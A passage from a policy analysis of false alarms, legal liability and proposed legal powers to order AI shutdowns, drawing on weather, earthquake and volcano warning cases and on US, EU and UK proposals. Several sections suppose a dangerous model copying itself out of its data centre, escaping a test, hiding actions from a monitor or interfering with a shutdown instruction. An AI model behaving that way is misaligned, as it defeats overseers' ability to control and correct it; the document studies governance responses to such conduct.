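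Each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds that players would follow an alarm by about 5% when they saw probabilities and by about 9% when they saw only recommendations. Showing probabilities therefore weakened the cry-wolf effect but didn't remove it. However, players who saw only recommendations were slightly better at holding off when no protection was needed. An official who wants people to act on real alarms and avoid needless action should probably give both the advice and the probability.

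Explaining how a warning system works helped much less than showing the probability. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the game calculated its recommendations, and found little evidence that this could replace showing the probability. Another experiment with the salting game tested a mathematical explanation and a plain account of why following the advice would give better results in the long run. Neither improved students' decisions or trust.

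Explaining afterwards why an event did not happen might work better, because many people distinguish a reasonable warning from a baseless one, but this approach has been tested less. Trainor and colleagues note that the United States has no official way of telling the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. People have to work out whether a warning was false from the weather outside, and may blame the forecaster for a storm that weakened at the last minute.

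Narrower warnings reduce the number of people who experience each false alarm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that warnings for whole counties took up 234 million person-hours a year between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. In 2007 the National Weather Service began drawing smaller warning areas around the expected path of each storm. This clearly saves time, but it is harder to establish whether it also makes people more likely to respond to the next warning, because forecasting methods changed over the same years.

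A warning meant for a small area can also reach the wrong people. On 9 January 2025, two days after the Eaton fire began, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near a new fire on the county's western edge, but it went to phones across the whole county of nearly 10 million residents. Officials sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but more mistaken alerts reached people the next day. The county's emergency management director begged residents not to disable the alerts on their phones.

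A congressional report that Representative Robert Garcia released in May 2025 found that staff had chosen the correct area, but the software had failed to pass it on to the federal alert system, probably because of a network fault. The message told people only that there was a warning in their area, so recipients far from the fire could not easily tell it was a mistake. Naming the fire and the neighbourhoods would have helped. The director's plea also points to a danger that surveys about trust can overlook, because people who turn off alerts will not receive the next one, even if they would have believed it.

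### Who would stop listening to an AI office

None of these studies concerned orders to companies, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. A shutdown order would go to a few firms that must comply, so it matches the column of the flood example where everyone responds and the lowest threshold is best. An emergency office therefore has less reason than a weather service to hold back after a false alarm.

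The public's response would still matter in some cases. An office might advise hospitals to prepare their backup systems, or ask companies not covered by an order to look for stolen credentials, and either could ignore the office. But a needless suspension might leave them better prepared, because it would show them which backups fail.

False alarms would probably do greater damage to the office's standing with people who can refuse to help it. Legislators could narrow its powers or cut its budget. Courts might demand stronger evidence before upholding another order. Allied governments would have to decide whether to shut down copies of a model in their own countries because of another country's warning, and several false alarms would give them a reason to refuse. An earlier false warning may have had a similar effect in August 2013, when the British House of Commons rejected military action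 in Syria. The prime minister acknowledged that the Iraq war, which followed faulty intelligence about weapons, had poisoned public opinion, though members of parliament had other reasons to vote against action in Syria.

The most serious harm from a false alarm may be that firms become less willing to report problems, because they often see the first evidence. A developer that lost $1 billion in a needless suspension has a reason to describe the next strange login as a testing error, or to spend another week investigating before telling anyone. Laws can require reports, but officials can't easily enforce that requirement when only the developer has seen the evidence.

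This gives a way to estimate K, the cost of the trust lost in a false alarm, which was earlier given an invented value of $3 billion. Suppose a timely order would avert $150 billion of damage from a real attack. If a false alarm lowers the chance that a developer reports that attack in time by two percentage points, the expected loss is $3 billion. But this assumes that a real attack will come. If the chance of one while the false alarm still affects reporting is only 10%, the expected loss is $300 million, and the shutdown threshold falls from 3.9% to about 2.2%. An official who wants to use the higher threshold should be able to say who would stop cooperating and how much difference that would make.

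Some of the remedies for weather warnings would probably work for AI shutdown orders too. An order could state that officials put the chance of an attack at 4%, so that people would not see a harmless outcome as a failed prediction. It should name the model, the version and the data centres it covers, to avoid a mistake like the one in Los Angeles. The office could also publish what investigators found after each suspension, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

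Publishing the findings matters more after an AI shutdown than after a tornado warning, because people may otherwise count a shutdown that prevented an attack as another false alarm.

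## How legal liability shifts the threshold

An official who shuts down a harmless AI model, or fails to stop a dangerous one, may have to defend the decision in court. If the law punishes one of these errors much more heavily than the other, the official has a private reason to act too early or too late.

### The official's private threshold

Let M be what a missed attack would cost the official in fines, legal fees or time in prison, and let F be the same for a needless shutdown. Both figures allow for the chance that nobody sues or prosecutes. An official who cared only about legal trouble would act when

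(1 − p)F < pM

which simplifies to

p > F/(F + M)

| Cost to the official of a missed attack | Cost to the official of a needless shutdown | Private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $490,000 | $10,000 | 2% |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| $490,000 | Nothing | Acts on any report |
| Nothing | $10,000 | Never acts |

In the invented case, the public's threshold was 2%, so legal penalties would lead the official to the right decision only if the penalty for a missed attack were 49 times the penalty for a needless shutdown. Most officials also care about the public, so their actual threshold will lie between the public's and the one that penalties alone would produce.

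In theory, negligence law avoids this problem because it punishes carelessness rather than bad luck. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is the cost-loss rule, so if courts applied it perfectly, an official who followed it would not be liable for either error.

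Judges and juries know the outcome, which makes a missed disaster look more foreseeable than it was. The people who sue are also unrepresentative of those harmed by wrong decisions. Bereaved families have a strong reason to sue after a flood, while a needless evacuation costs each household too little to justify a lawsuit. With AI, this imbalance could be reversed. A needless shutdown might cost one developer $1 billion, and that developer can afford excellent lawyers, while the victims of a missed attack could be scattered across many countries.

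### L'Aquila

The best-known prosecution over a disaster warning followed the earthquake at L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small and medium tremors had shaken the city for months, and a laboratory technician had "predicted" a large earthquake from radon gas, as Science Chronicle (2016) recounts. On 31 March 2009 the government's Major Risks Commission met there to assess the danger. It concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but impossible to rule out, according to the Earth science magazine Eos. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

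Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had publicly reassured residents that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, a claim that most experts reject. According to Eos, he recorded the interview before his meeting with the scientists began, so he was not misreporting what they told him there.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Some residents used to leave their homes after a tremor. Billi ruled that the reassurance led 29 of the victims to stay indoors, according to MirTesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*. In his 943-page written reasons, he accused the defendants of "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection, Physics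 World reported.

Billi convicted the scientists of failing in their legal duties by making a superficial analysis of the risk (ZME Science, 2015). Many people still believe that Italy tried them for failing to predict an earthquake, but Billi said explicitly that this was not their offence. The actual charge was more reasonable, but it was still weak against the six, who had not given the interview and whose view of the probability was defensible.

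On appeal, the defence argued that the scientists could not be held responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, and that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did (*Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, Scientific American). In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted all six scientists. They upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but reduced his punishment to a suspended two-year sentence (*Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*, Science Media Centre). Italy's highest criminal court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 (*Verdict of the Supreme Court*, INGV) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

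The only conviction that survived appeal was for false reassurance. An official who had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and had ordered nothing, would probably have avoided conviction. This suggests that an official who decides to wait during an AI emergency should say "we think an attack is unlikely" rather than "there is no danger". But an acquittal that takes six years is still an ordeal. The chairman of the Major Risks Commission and several colleagues resigned after the 2012 verdict, so Italy lost some of its advisers before the appeal judges corrected that verdict.

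The convictions may also have made Italian officials quicker to warn. At the end of January 2013, about three months after the verdict, authorities in Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany, advised residents to spend the night outdoors because more earthquakes might follow a moderate one from a few days earlier. Thousands did so, and no large earthquake came. Commentators quickly linked the alert to L'Aquila.

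The timing fits, but a single alert can't establish the cause. An earthquake had killed more than 100 people in Garfagnana in 1920, and sleeping in a car for one night is a cheap precaution. If it cost each resident €50 and would have saved one in 100 of them in a large earthquake, then with a life valued at the €800,000 that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, the alert would be justified when the probability of such an earthquake was above about 0.6%. The chance of a much larger earthquake in the days after a moderate one is usually about that high or lower, so the alert was arguable either way.

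### Other prosecutions and lawsuits

The L'Aquila case is unusual because a conviction was upheld on appeal. In four later disasters, no court has yet held a public official or agency liable for failing to warn the public in time.

| Disaster | Accused or sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Ontake, Japan, 2014 | The state and Nagano prefecture | High Court found neither liable in 2024 |
| Whakaari, New Zealand, 2019 | The national emergency agency and the volcano-monitoring institute | Judge dismissed the charges about public safety in 2022 |
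| Ahr valley, Germany, 2021 | The district's chief administrator and a member of the crisis team | Prosecutors closed the investigation in 2024 |
| Valencia, Spain, 2024 | Two regional emergency officials | Investigation still open in October 2026 |

Mount Ontake is the most useful of these for anyone writing a trigger. The volcano erupted on 27 September 2014, killing 58 people and leaving five missing, most of them hikers. The Japan Meteorological Agency had kept its alert at Level 1, the lowest. Its written criteria listed at least 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day as one of several signs for moving to Level 2. The agency counted 52 on 10 September and 85 the next day.

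Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that 32 plaintiffs sued for 376 million yen over the deaths. In 2022 a district court found that officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the volcanic alert at Level 1 without sufficiently considering the data. It still rejected the claim, because the authorities would not have closed the mountain in time even if the agency had raised the alert. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court also rejected the claim, but found no breach.

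In its judgment, available from the Courts of Japan, the High Court relied heavily on a note in the margin of the criteria. Under that note, the criteria were a guide, and staff were to consider other observations too. Staff therefore had discretion, and their decision was unlawful only if it was "markedly unreasonable", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's summary. The judges thought it was not. Ontake had produced more than 50 earthquakes a day in 1988 and 1992 without erupting. Before a small eruption in 2007, it had produced 164 in one day, followed by continuous trembling. In 2014, instruments did not detect such trembling until the day of the eruption.

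Some of this reasoning appears to conflict with the cost-loss rule. The plaintiffs argued that the agency should have considered how many hikers were on the mountain, since the climbing season had not ended. The judges replied that the alert level should depend on the probability of an eruption and that the number of people near the crater should hardly affect it. Under the cost-loss rule, more people near the crater increase the possible loss and so lower the threshold for a warning. On 25 September, a participant at an agency meeting had said that the mountain might be swelling slightly. The judges held that being unable to rule this out was not enough to justify a warning. However, even an uncertain sign should slightly raise the estimated probability of an eruption.

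After the eruption the agency deleted the marginal note, so any one of the listed signs now requires Level 2. The High Court held that this change did not affect how to read the criteria in force in 2014. But if the same signs appeared today and staff did nothing, they could no longer rely on the note in their defence.

In New Zealand, the workplace regulator WorkSafe charged 13 parties after the volcanic island of Whakaari erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people. One was the National Emergency Management Agency, which faced a fine of up to NZ$1.5 million for allegedly failing to communicate the risk to the landowners and the public (RNZ's *Whakaari eruption*, 2022). Judge Thomas dismissed the charge in *WorkSafe New Zealand v National Emergency Management Agency* (2022). The law firm Russell McVeagh explains that the agency's duties under workplace safety law did not extend to warning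 the public about the volcano. According to the NZ Herald, WorkSafe later accepted that it had no grounds for the charge, and the agency received NZ$40,000 towards its costs. WorkSafe then offered no evidence on a similar charge against GNS Science, the institute that monitors the volcano (District Court of New Zealand, 2022).

A judge fined the company that held the island NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay victims NZ$4,880,000, but the company won its appeal in February 2025 because it did not manage or control the tours it licensed (Courts of New Zealand, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, 2025). The appeal judge noted that a risk assessment from GNS Science would have alerted the company to the rising danger (Akoorie, *Owners of Whakaari/White Island Andrew, James and Peter Buttle*). So this law did not require GNS Science, which understood the danger, to warn tourists,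 or require the company, which could have withdrawn permission for the tours, to ask about the danger. The same problem could easily arise in an AI incident if a security firm sees the evidence, a cloud company can cut off the model, and the law doesn't require them to talk to each other.

A flood in Germany's Ahr valley killed more than 130 people in July 2021. Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the district's chief administrator and another member of the crisis team for negligent homicide over late warnings and evacuations. They closed the case in April 2024 because the flood had been far worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and because they could not prove that an earlier warning would have saved particular victims.

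Officials in Valencia face greater legal danger. Floods killed more than 220 people in the province on 29 October 2024, and the regional government did not send its alert to mobile phones until 8:11 p.m., when water had already swept through several towns. In an order of October 2026, the investigating judge saw "clear indications" that deaths in La Torre, on the edge of Valencia city, would have been avoidable if the regional minister Salomé Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, had done their jobs (El Salto's *La jueza de la dana apunta a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026)). *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the judge thinks an alert telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives.

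These are an investigating judge's provisional views, and no court has convicted anyone. The inquiry was still open two years after the flood. Carlos Mazón, the region's president during the flood, had joined the proceedings, and *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes him as a kind of "potential" suspect. Convictions for a late alert would be a much stronger warning to officials than L'Aquila.

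### Why it helps officials if acting would have failed

Claimants and prosecutors in several of these cases struggled to show that a warning would have worked. The same problem decided the largest claim against the Japanese state over Fukushima. About 3,700 residents argued that the government should have ordered the plant's operator to prepare for a tsunami. AP reported that Japan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the state was not liable, because a sea wall built to the estimates available at the time would not have stopped the tsunami.

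Whether acting would have prevented the harm is a question about r in the cost-loss rule, the share of the loss that acting averts. The question is fair because nobody should have to pay for harm they could not have prevented, but it also rewards slowness. The district court in the Ontake case rejected the claim partly because closing the mountain would have taken too long, so an agency with a faster procedure might have lost the case.

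An AI emergency office could benefit in the same way if copies of a dangerous model were already running elsewhere, because victims would find it hard to prove that a shutdown would have saved them. The longer the office waited, the harder the proof would become. To address this, legislators could give the office a separate duty to be ready, such as completing a test shutdown within two hours once a year. An inspector could enforce that duty without proving that anyone had died.

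### American law and the mandatory trigger

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US federal government for its employees' negligence. Since 1988, the government has usually taken the employee's place as the defendant, which protects the employee from personal liability. The act's discretionary-function exception blocks claims about official judgements based on public policy, even when those judgements were careless.

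The Supreme Court set out how to apply the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), which concerned a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy specifically required a course of action, the official had none, and the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the exception applies only if the decision was of a kind that involves weighing public policy. The Berkovitz family could therefore sue over their allegation that an agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that its rules required.

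*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) broadened the exception. It concerned regulators who had become closely involved in running a failing savings bank. The Supreme Court held that even day-to-day decisions can qualify, and that courts should presume that an official with discretion used it for policy reasons. The decision only has to be open to policy analysis, whatever the official was actually thinking.

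Weather warnings had already received this protection. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of fishermen who died in a storm off Cape Cod sued because the National Weather Service had failed to forecast it. A government buoy in the area had a broken wind sensor. The trial judge found the government liable, but a federal appeals court reversed because forecasting the weather and deciding when to repair buoys were matters of discretion.

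Most decisions about whether to shut down an AI model would easily pass both parts of the test. An official weighing a possible attack against disruption to hospitals and banks is clearly making a policy judgement. So the government would probably not have to pay the victims of an attack if the official waited, or patients harmed if the official ordered a shutdown.

A written trigger can remove the government's immunity. Suppose a regulation says that the office must restrict a model once two outside companies confirm unexplained logins. If the office does nothing, it has ignored a specific requirement, and the government loses its immunity for the failure. If the regulation says "may" instead of "must", the government keeps its immunity. Agency lawyers will therefore tend to prefer "may", even where "must" would save more lives. The marginal note in Japan had much the same effect.

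Losing the exception would expose the government to less liability than it might seem, because victims would still have to show that a private person would owe damages under state law for similar conduct, and many states recognise no general duty to protect strangers. The Federal Tort Claims Act also protects employees who carry out a statute or regulation with due care, even if a court later finds it invalid. A mandatory trigger would thus protect an official who obeys it and expose the government when an official ignores it, which is roughly what its drafters would want.

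A trigger that an official can override only with signed reasons, as suggested for Lee County, would probably be the best compromise. The official still has a choice, so a signed refusal should keep its immunity. If nobody signs and the office fails to act, no one has exercised discretion, and victims could argue that the exception does not apply. No court has ruled on such a clause for AI, so its drafters should state explicitly that a signed refusal is a policy decision.

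### Compensation for needless action

People who evacuate for a hurricane that turns away rarely receive compensation for hotel bills or lost wages. Businesses have a better claim to compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use.

Whether the government owes a developer compensation for an AI shutdown may depend on whether it takes over the developer's operations. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would dig more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. But when the government seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, it had to pay for losses it caused while running one of them (*United States v.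 Pewee Coal Co.*, 1951). An order to suspend a model is more like the gold mine closure. If officials took control of the developer's data centre and ran it themselves, the coal case would be the closer match.

The government can also rely on necessity, an old defence for destroying property to prevent a public disaster. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate had a house blown up to stop the flames. The owner sued over goods he could otherwise have rescued. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's highest court held that the magistrate was not personally liable. The defence generally requires only a reasonable belief that disaster is imminent, so a false alarm would not defeat it. It would fit an attack that might begin tonight much better than one that might come within a year. American courts still disagree about how far it limits the constitutional right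 to compensation.

An order that limits a business without taking it over can still require compensation if it goes too far. Courts weigh its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Most claims over closures during the COVID-19 pandemic failed, but in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed landlords to pursue a claim over a national ban on evictions, so an emergency does not rule out compensation. A one-day suspension of an AI model on credible evidence would almost certainly not require compensation, but a six-month suspension that officials kept renewing without new evidence would be riskier.

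German police law has a different solution, which suits false alarms well. The authorities may act against someone who reasonably appears dangerous. If that person turns out to be harmless and was not to blame for appearing dangerous, the state generally owes compensation. Whether officials were right to act and who should bear the cost are therefore separate questions, whereas American courts mostly have to answer both at once.

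### Who could sue over an AI order

If an official suspended the model using unexplained credentials and the model proved harmless, the developer could ask a court to lift the order and claim compensation for a taking. The developer would be most likely to win compensation if the suspension was long or officials seized its equipment.

The model's customers would have a weaker case. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A bank that had paid for a year's access to a suspended model would be in a similar position. Its losses might be larger than the developer's and should be counted in the cost of a shutdown, but a court would not make the government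 pay them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. To win damages for a mistaken order, the developer would have to show that the Commission committed a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect the developer. That standard leaves officials a wide margin for error, as does the Japanese test of whether a decision was markedly unreasonable.

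A developer that complies with a government order to suspend its model is well protected against claims from its customers. American contract law generally excuses a company that cannot fulfill a contract because it is obeying a government order in good faith, and for sales of goods this applies even if the order later proves invalid. The excuse can fail if the developer's own carelessness led to the order, and it does not cover harm the model did before the suspension. Congress could remove some of the doubt by copying the provision of the Defense Production Act that shields companies from damages when they comply with an order issued under it.

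A developer that refuses a shutdown order risks the legal penalty, and far greater liability if harm follows. The victims' lawyers would show the jury a dated official warning that the developer chose to ignore. If no harm follows, the developer may still face the penalty, because its duty to obey depended on what officials knew when they gave the order.

**A developer that pauses voluntarily** is in the most awkward position, because it has no order to show its customers. Its contracts determine whether it owes them damages, and a large customer may have negotiated a promise of continuous service. A jury could also take the pause as evidence that the developer knew its model was dangerous. American rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, but they give much less protection to a company that paused before anyone was hurt, for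 example one that then restarted its model too soon and caused an injury.

A developer with ambiguous evidence may prefer to wait for an official order, and would lose hours doing so. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance each hour of getting a copy of itself out. If the developer spent six hours obtaining an official signature, the model would have a 47% chance of succeeding. Developers could include in every contract a right to suspend service on reasonable suspicion of serious harm. Legislators could treat a short pause as if officials had ordered it, provided the developer reports its evidence within a few hours.

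Managers also face claims from their own shareholders. Before the Fukushima accident, the operator TEPCO had estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant. In a shareholder suit, a court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay 13.3 trillion yen ($92 billion) for failing to act. Hasegawa and Gardin (2025) reported in *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* that the Tokyo High Court overturned that verdict in June 2025. According to the blogger hi7664taku (2025), in *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers*, the judges did not think the estimate was sufficient reason to stop all the reactors. The two courts reached opposite conclusions on the same evidence, so an AI developer's managers can learn very little from the case about how strong a warning must be before they are liable for not acting on it.

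In a criminal case, prosecutors accused TEPCO's executives of causing the Fukushima accident and, through it, the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients who had to evacuate. The Supreme Court made the acquittal of two of the executives final in March 2025 (AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025)). By the prosecutors' logic, a patient harmed by an AI shutdown might sue the developer whose negligence made it necessary. The developer would then have a financial reason to help hospitals prepare fallbacks.

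### Protecting officials without removing responsibility

**Good-faith immunity** would protect officials from personal liability unless they were dishonest or grossly careless. Its effect on the threshold depends on which errors it covers. If it protects only officials who act, F falls to zero while M remains, so they have a reason to act on every report. If it protects only those who wait, they have a reason to ignore every report. Immunity should therefore cover both decisions equally. It should not cover statements an official knows to be unfounded, since L'Aquila suggests that false reassurance is easier to judge fairly than a difficult decision about probabilities.

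Immunity also removes a reason to be careful. This matters less if the office is accountable in other ways, such as through dismissal or a public inquiry. An inquiry may well reveal more than a trial, because witnesses who fear prison have reason to say little.

A written record of the reasons for a decision helps an honest official under any legal test. The record should give the estimated probability, the consequences of acting needlessly and of failing to act when needed, how much harm acting would avert, and the time of the decision. In the Ontake case, the agency benefited from an email its staff had sent to outside experts on 17 September 2014, ten days before the eruption, saying that they did not plan to raise the alert unless activity changed. The experts did not object.

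That email also shows how a record can mislead, because one of the experts who raised no objection later testified to having felt uneasy about the plan but lacking the knowledge to argue against it. If the agency had asked each expert for a probability, the record would have included that unease. Officials may also write less if they expect lawyers to read it. To reduce that fear, the law could stop claimants from using an honest estimate as proof of negligence merely because it turned out to be wrong.

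**Separating scientific advice from the decision** would have helped at L'Aquila, where an official on the expert commission also reassured the public. Scientists should state the probability in writing, and a different person should decide what to do and explain the decision. If that person misstates the advice, the scientists need a quick way to correct the error publicly. Prosecutors could still charge everyone involved, but a court could much more easily see who was responsible for what. For AI, the separation should also keep the developer's engineers, who may be the best-informed advisers, from having to approve a shutdown order against their own employer.

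A compensation fund could pay a developer after a needless shutdown. The US Department of Agriculture similarly pays poultry farmers for birds it orders destroyed to stop avian flu. This makes farmers more willing to report sick birds. A fund for AI could pay only developers that reported the problem promptly and had not caused it through carelessness.

Whether the fund is worth its cost depends mainly on how much it improves reporting. Suppose a needless week-long suspension costs a developer $1 billion in revenue and the fund repays all of it. The repayment only transfers money, but raising it through taxes might cost the economy another $250 million. In the earlier example, developers held back reports after one false alarm, which caused an average loss of $300 million. The fund would be just worth having if repayment prevented all of that loss, but would cost more than it saved if repayment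 prevented only half. In that case, repaying the developer's lost profit instead of its whole revenue might be better value.

Compensation should not come from the emergency office's own budget. An office that had to pay $1 billion after every false alarm, but received nothing for the attacks it prevented, would almost never order a shutdown. If compensation comes from general taxation, the office needs some other reason to take the developer's losses seriously, such as having to publish its estimate of them with each order.

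## Who may order an AI shutdown, on what proof, and whether it would work

Few officials have the power to order an AI shutdown, and the proposals to create that power differ widely in how much proof they would require.

### Legal standards as probabilities

A phrase such as "reasonable grounds to believe" sets a probability threshold, though lawmakers rarely write the number into a statute. In a survey that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, US federal judges on average took "reasonable suspicion" to mean a probability of about 30% and "probable cause" about 45%. Some standards are much lower. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court reasoned that an asylum seeker can have a well-founded fear of persecution even if the chance is only 10%.

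The threshold for acting also depends on what the official has to be sure of. In the earlier event tree for the unexplained credentials, logins that were not part of a test had a 40% chance of being an attack, which had a 50% chance of causing the full $300 billion loss. If the law required an official to be 50% sure that the logins were not part of a test, the official could act only once the chance of the full loss reached 50% × 40% × 50%, or 10%. If the law instead required 50% certainty of the full loss, the official could never act on the logins alone, because even proof that they weren't part of a test would raise the chance only to 20%. Both standards are stricter than the cost-loss rule, which gave a threshold of 2%.

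### The AI Kill Switch Act

US House records show that the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July 2026. It is still a proposal and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. As written, they would not cover the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented computers. It is also unclear whether they cover a model that a large developer uses only internally.

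The secretary could order a company to stop or restrict a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include serious harm and three kinds of conduct that may have hurt nobody: interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

The bill doesn't state how sure the secretary must be that an incident has occurred. If courts require it to be more likely than not, an official dealing with the unexplained credentials would have to wait until the chance of the full loss reached about 10%, five times the cost-loss threshold. But if a model has certainly hidden a trivial action from a monitor, such as deleting a temporary file, the secretary could act even if the chance of a catastrophe was one in 10,000. The main safeguard is that the action must be "proportionate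 to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The power is therefore too narrow to cover ambiguous warnings of a catastrophe, and it may also let the secretary act too readily on minor incidents that certainly happened.

The bill uses a lower standard, "credible risk", elsewhere. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle, restrict or suspend a model when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. But the secretary still could not order those steps until an incident had occurred. Letting the secretary order short, reversible steps on a credible risk would fit the cost-loss rule much better, since in the earlier example capping a model's outgoing data was justified at a probability of only 0.33%.

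Incidents during red-teaming "or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour in a controlled environment. The exclusion is sensible because developers would test less thoroughly if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. However, it is hard to apply to a model that escapes from a test. Conduct outside the controlled environment is probably no longer red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue for days that the strange logins were part of a test.

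Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. This is far too long for an official who needs to stop a model from copying itself. Even if the chance of a copy getting out was only one in 1,000 each hour, the chance that at least one had got out would reach 30% by the deadline.

An order stays in force while a company appeals it. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours might get its first answer on the seventh day, when a week-long suspension would be ending anyway. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. This process is reasonable for a short emergency, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

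The penalties may be too small to deter defiance. A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. The developer in the earlier example lost $1 billion in revenue from a week's suspension, or about $143 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. Open defiance is still unlikely, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that ignored it would risk enormous lawsuits if harm followed.

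### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. In response, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

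One advantage of going to court is that a judge is less exposed to political pressure than a minister. Another is that the developer may be able to show that officials have misread the evidence. American federal judges can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. But if a dangerous model had a 10% chance each hour of getting a copy of itself out, even three hours in court would give it a 27% chance.

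The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example of a model helping someone build a biological weapon, a shutdown might help only if ordered today, even though the attack is months away. A better test would be whether the last good chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

Judges could also disagree about what a catastrophic risk is. Faced with a 4% chance of losing $300 billion tonight, one judge might refuse the order because a catastrophe was unlikely, and another might grant it because the risk was intolerable. Congress could avoid this by telling courts to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of the order.

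### Export controls, the EU and California

The US Commerce Department can already act faster by sending a company an export-control letter, which requires a licence for certain exports because they carry an "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use, such as helping a weapons programme. Officials don't have to show that anything has happened, and the law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. The US government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. In a House of Commons debate that month (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), an MP cited the withdrawal of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 as a warning about British dependence on American technology.

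An export-control letter restricts who may receive a technology but does not shut it down. It could therefore prevent much of the harm if a foreign group were misusing the model, but little if the model itself were attacking American companies from an American data centre.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model when "necessary and appropriate". It can require measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but can skip this step in urgent cases.

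California can punish a developer for breaking the safety rules in SB 53, but it has no power to order an immediate shutdown. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. The late 2026 proposal for a state shutdown power suggests that opinion in California has changed since then.

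### Britain's rejected proposals

British legislators tried to add shutdown powers to a cybersecurity bill. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a clause from the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), would let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of an important network. The compromise would also need a "reasonable likelihood" of causing large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. British courts use a similar phrase in asylum cases, where it means much less than an even chance. If "reasonable likelihood" meant about 10% in this clause, the minister could act well before a catastrophe was probable, but only once there were signs of a compromise.

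UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes one from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would let the AI Security Institute suspend a frontier system if it failed the institute's safety standards and its capabilities posed a "material risk" to essential networks. The institute could act before anything went wrong, but it would first have to write the standards and inspect the system. Clement-Jones also called for powers to shut down dangerous systems and data centres as a "vital safety net", according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026).

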